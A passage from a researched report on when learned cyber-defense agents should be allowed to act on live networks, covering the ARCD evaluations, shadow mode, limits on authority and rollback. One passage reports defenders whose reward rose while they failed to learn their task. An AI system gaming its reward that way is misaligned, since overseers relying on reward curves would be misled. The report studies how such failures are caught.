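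FOE-Dreamer faced user activity that looked like an attack, yet it easily beat doing nothing against both attackers, probably because it had trained with the same kind of noise. But the comparison with the Swedish defenders is loose, since the networks, costs and attackers all differ, and doing nothing was a much worse choice on Du and Kiekintveld's network.

Measuring the target's noise and adding it to the simulator would give some of the same benefit with fewer resources. CSLE, the training platform from the section on priorities, already does roughly this. It trains defenders in a simulator that uses statistics measured on an emulated network, then tests them on that network. Nyberg and colleagues had measured a false alert rate of 3.3 percent but trained their better defender at 1 percent. Retraining it at the measured rate would show how much that mismatch worsened its results. Nyberg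 and colleagues also suggest training first in the simulator and then continuing with data from the network itself.

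## What evidence would justify letting a defender act on a live network?

Nobody appears to have published a pass mark that a learned defender must reach before it may act on a live network. The closest to a worked procedure comes from Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), the British program that also produced VIRA and the ship defenders. ARCD ran for four years, until March 2025, and Frazer-Nash awarded more than 100 research tasks under it, worth over £20 million.

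### How the British program tested its defenders

ARCD separated the people who built defenders from the people who judged them. According to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, Frazer-Nash was responsible for the defenders, while QinetiQ, a British defense company, ran the tests and supplied the environments. In the project that brought the two sides together, three companies trained defenders in PrimAITE. QinetiQ tested them there and moved the best one to a more realistic environment called PalisAIDE.

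Both environments represent a military communications network with two types of attacker and a range of users. PrimAITE simulates that network, while PalisAIDE is a cyber range in Microsoft's cloud. Software called ARCHON passes observations from either environment to the defender and carries out the defender's actions, so QinetiQ could run the same defender in both with little extra work.

QinetiQ's April 2025 account describes a six-phase process built around repeated testing and refinement. The evaluators identify the main risks, gather evidence about them and update their estimates, and the developers use the results to improve their defenders. This is a sensible way to build a defender, but a test becomes part of the training once developers have adjusted to its results several times. A deployment decision would need scenarios on which the developers had never received feedback, and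 QinetiQ's account doesn't mention reserving any.

### Mission success and harm on a quiet day

QinetiQ judged the defenders by how well the network's users could meet four mission objectives, so that the results would be meaningful to the military. An officer can use the finding that a defender kept a unit's messages flowing, but probably not a score of −190.

Another ARCD project shows why it is risky to judge a defender by reward alone. The company Decision Lab built a tool for checking the quality of training. According to Frazer-Nash, the tool could identify defenders whose average reward was rising although they weren't learning to complete their task. A developer who looked only at the reward curve would have approved them. A measure of mission success will also miss stolen information if no objective covers it, as with the convoy reward.

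The evaluators compared the network's performance with and without an attack. They also measured any harm the defender did when there was no attack. The table uses invented figures to show why that matters.

| Share of mission objectives met | No attack | Attack under way |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 95% | 60% |
| With the defender | 93% | 85% |

The defender gains 25 points during an attack and loses 2 points the rest of the time. If the network is under attack for a fraction p of the time, the defender helps overall only when

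25p > 2(1 − p), or p > 0.074

The defender breaks even at about 27 days of attack a year. On a network with fewer, it would do more harm than good, even though it looks excellent in any test that always includes an attack, like those on the Swedish range. Cutting the harm on quiet days from 2 points to 0.1 would lower the break-even to about a day and a half a year. For most organizations, that would help more than a better response to attacks.

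### What the move to PalisAIDE revealed

QinetiQ reports that moving the defenders out of simulation exposed differences in how the environments were configured, and that more varied training could make the defenders more robust. It published no scores, so nobody outside the program can tell how much performance the defenders lost or how much harm they did when there was no attack.

QinetiQ is also describing its own work. It was independent of the teams that trained the defenders, so those teams couldn't pick tests that favored their own agents. But QinetiQ supplied both environments and judged the results, so if both environments had produced unrealistic alerts, QinetiQ would have had to notice its own mistake.

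QinetiQ lists a framework for accepting defenders into service as future work. The program therefore demonstrated a way to examine a defender but did not determine how good the results must be before a defender is accepted.

### Matching the evidence to the authority

CSET's roadmap recommends setting targets for a defender's ability and trustworthiness according to the risk of the decisions it is allowed to make. A defender that can only block one connection would need less evidence than one that can wipe a server. Besides the supervisor controls described earlier, CSET wants evidence that a defender can adapt to new threats, resist theft and tampering, and work on a network that differs from its training environment. It also warns that no set of tests can cover every situation.

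In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory recommend building several small defenders, each with one job. A security team could then test each one more easily and remove it without losing the rest. They also point out a basic gap in the evidence, which is that researchers have rarely studied whether the actions in the simulators would work in a real security team, or whether the team's policies would let a program take them.

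Oesch and colleagues also changed how often a CybORG defender detects the attacker, using probabilities they considered realistic, such as 50 percent for a new user account, 15 percent for a new process and 5 percent for a new session. These probabilities affected the defender's performance, and Oesch and colleagues warn that a defender trained with the wrong ones may fail in a real environment. A company should therefore ask where the detection rates in a test came from.

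CASTLE, a program run by the US military research agency DARPA, requires developers to show that their defenders work on part of an existing network. That would be stronger evidence than a cyber range can give. Oesch and colleagues caution that even then, retraining the defender for another organization's network wouldn't be trivial.

### Running without authority to act

A company can collect evidence from its own network by running a defender in shadow mode, where it receives live alerts and records what it would do but can't send commands. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) lists shadow-mode results among seven conditions for letting a defender act.

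Shadow mode would catch a defender that mistakes the nightly backup for an attack, or one that relies on alerts the company's tools don't produce. But showing that mistakes are rare takes a long time. Suppose the defender goes 90 days without proposing a wrong isolation. If such mistakes happen at random and at a steady rate, the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/90 per day, or about one a month. To show that the rate is below one a year, the company would need three years without a mistake.

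Few networks stay the same for 90 days. Oesch and colleagues expect organizations to retrain their defenders rapidly as threats change, and retraining can produce a noticeably different policy, as it did with KEEP. A company that retrains every month would never collect 90 days of evidence about any one policy. The company could either freeze the policy and let it go out of date, or accept weaker evidence for each new version.

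Shadow mode also can't show the effects of the defender's actions, because they are never carried out. If the defender proposes isolating a server, everything it sees afterward comes from a network where the server is still connected. The Swedish isolation command that also blocked a machine's alerts would have looked harmless in shadow mode. And since real intrusions are rare, the company would have to stage attacks to find out which ones the defender misses.

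### Limiting the defender to actions that staff can undo

For the next stage, Kang and colleagues borrow an idea from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the conditions in which a car may drive itself. A company would do the same for its defender by listing permitted combinations:

permitted ⊆ assets × times × data sensitivity × actions

In one example, the defender may isolate a machine that no live service depends on, but needs two people's approval to isolate a customer-facing one. It may never revoke login credentials across the whole organization. If its information about planned maintenance is missing or out of date, it can only give advice.

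Kang and colleagues define four levels of authority. At the first, the defender only advises. At the second, it may take actions that staff can undo within a set time. At the third, it may take high-impact actions that the company has authorized in advance and reviews afterward. The fourth, a halt, suspends the defender. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) also call for bounded autonomy, with explicit thresholds at which a person must step in.

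The ARCD program began to apply such limits. Frazer-Nash describes VIRA as the program's first defender to use rules of engagement, which adjust the actions VIRA selects.

Limits on a defender's authority reduce the damage from a bad decision, whether the cause is a flawed reward or a false alert. A defender that can't wipe machines, for example, won't wipe a healthy server. But limits on individual actions may not prevent harm that builds up. A defender that isolates 30 office computers one at a time may stay within its authority at every step and still close the office, so the company would also need a cap on how many machines can be offline at once.

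A restricted defender can also be too weak. If a company took *Restore* away from a CAGE 2 policy trained to rely on it, the policy might keep trying and failing to use *Remove* against an attacker with root access. Results for the unrestricted policy wouldn't show how the restricted one behaves, so the company would have to test the restricted version.

### Rehearsing the way back

An action is reversible only if somebody can reverse it in time. Kang and colleagues propose that staff rehearse each rollback and measure how long it takes to restore service. A rehearsal could reveal, for example, that the password for reconnecting a server is stored on that server. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the defender would lose its authority to act until staff have tested the rollback again.

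A rollback can't undo an outage that customers have already had. In one scenario, a defender sees a program renaming files in bulk on a critical server, which looks like ransomware. It disconnects the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account the server's software uses. But staff are actually carrying out an approved migration, and the defender's response cuts customers off from the service.

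Kang and colleagues apply four checks to this incident. The records are complete, a qualified person could have intervened in time, and the rollback works. Only the check on permitted conditions fails, because nobody had told the system about the migration. Customers still had an outage even though the other three checks passed. The rollback shortened the outage, but it couldn't begin until somebody noticed the mistake. If the defender had correctly shut out an intruder, a mistaken rollback would also let the intruder back in.

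The scenario also contains an inconsistency that Kang and colleagues don't discuss. A defender with authority only for reversible actions freezes the account, but elsewhere they give freezing such an account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action. If the framework's designers can classify the same action in two ways, a busy security team probably will too. Their scenarios are illustrations, and they didn't measure how the framework performs in a working security team.

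### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

A defender could also hand control to a person when the situation looks too different from its training. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related design. The system learns a model of cause and effect from security data and allows only actions that fit the model. It then computes a score that determines whether it acts alone or refers the decision to a person.

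In ARCD, a company called Advai built a defender that tracks how uncertain its knowledge of the network is. Frazer-Nash reports that on a 35-machine network in PrimAITE, the defender handled up to 118 attacks per episode and earned 22 times the average reward of a PPO defender after limited training. These results show that it learned quickly, but not whether it was uncertain at the right moments. To test that, researchers would have to measure how often it raises a warning in situations it hasn't trained for and how often it does so in ordinary ones, neither of which Frazer-Nash reports.

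A good detector of this kind would catch a new part of the network or an attacker's tool that produces strange alerts, but it could easily miss a change in what a familiar observation means. In the Apple team's test, swapping two servers did not change the observation's format, so a detector that checked only the observation might have detected nothing until the decoys failed. An attacker could also generate strange traffic to make the defender request help while the real intrusion continues elsewhere.

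### The case for deploying soon

The argument for early deployment starts with the speed of attacks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that AI attackers could carry out multistage attacks on realistic networks in minutes, for tens of dollars. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes an intrusion campaign, reported in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, according to Anthropic's assessment. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defense. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the United States has to act quickly if its defenders are to detect attacks and recover from them at machine speed.

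Tests have measured the attackers' speed, at least on research networks, but not how much a learned defender would help against them on a live network. The policy arguments also concern AI in general, and an argument for using language models to find software flaws doesn't support letting a reinforcement-learning policy disconnect servers.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers also found that deception slowed most of the AI attackers. A company can set up decoys in advance without giving a program authority to interrupt anything. As another alternative, CSET suggests slowing the network or switching to manual control during an attack so that people can keep up. Speed is a good reason to automate decoys and narrow blocks, but a weaker reason to automate resets.

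Supporters can also argue that fixed playbooks already act without anyone watching, so a learned defender only has to be better than a playbook. Kang and colleagues partly disagree. They say fully unattended defense isn't yet ordinary practice, although security tools increasingly run playbooks. Kang and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as an example of the great harm ordinary security software can do, though the outage didn't involve a defender wrongly containing an intrusion.

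Comparisons between trained defenders and hand-written rules have had mixed results. In an early ARCD experiment in PrimAITE, a PPO defender earned more reward than rules written with a human expert in about half of cases. It also coped with an accidental fault in the network's configuration that the rules did not handle. On the Swedish range, the defender trained with noise beat a hand-written rule, but against the direct attacker both did worse than doing nothing. Beating a rule is therefore enough only if the rule itself is better than doing nothing.

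### The case for waiting

The first objection is that nobody can trace a learned policy's errors to a faulty rule and change that rule, as they could with a playbook. Fixing the policy usually means retraining it, and the evidence collected about the old version then applies less well to the new one.

Researchers have tested whether explanations help, but only on a small scale. Frazer-Nash describes an ARCD study in which people who respond to cyberattacks used information about the scenario to work out why defenders had acted. They had trouble with negative SHAP scores and wanted higher-level explanations, which is evidence that current explanations are hard to read. No test on a live network has shown whether a learned defender's errors are more frequent or more harmful than a playbook's.

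The second objection is that the defender gives attackers a new target. Researchers have tested part of this claim by training attackers against the CAGE 2 winner, which exposed the weaknesses described in an earlier section. But those attackers won by choosing better moves, without forging alerts or stealing the policy.

CSET warns that a defender running on the machines it protects is easy to steal and study, while one running in a separate data center depends on a connection that attackers may interfere with. Testing for these weaknesses properly requires people who are trying to break the defender. Frazer-Nash announced a five-day exercise of that kind, the first in ARCD, but its newsletter came out before the exercise and so contains no results.

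Attackers can also exploit playbooks. An attacker who knows that a company disconnects any server where files are renamed in bulk can take a server offline by renaming its files. A learned policy may be harder to predict, but it is also harder to check for triggers like this.

In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterer, Hauptman and colleagues (2025) call for coordinated research on responsible use, but they also worry that holding back would mean giving up the technology's advantages while adversaries adopt it.

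A company could test part of the disagreement by running a learned defender in shadow mode, with no authority to act, beside its existing playbook. It could stage occasional attacks and, after a few months, compare how many healthy machines each would have interrupted and how many staged intrusions each would have missed, counting only the actions available to both. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.
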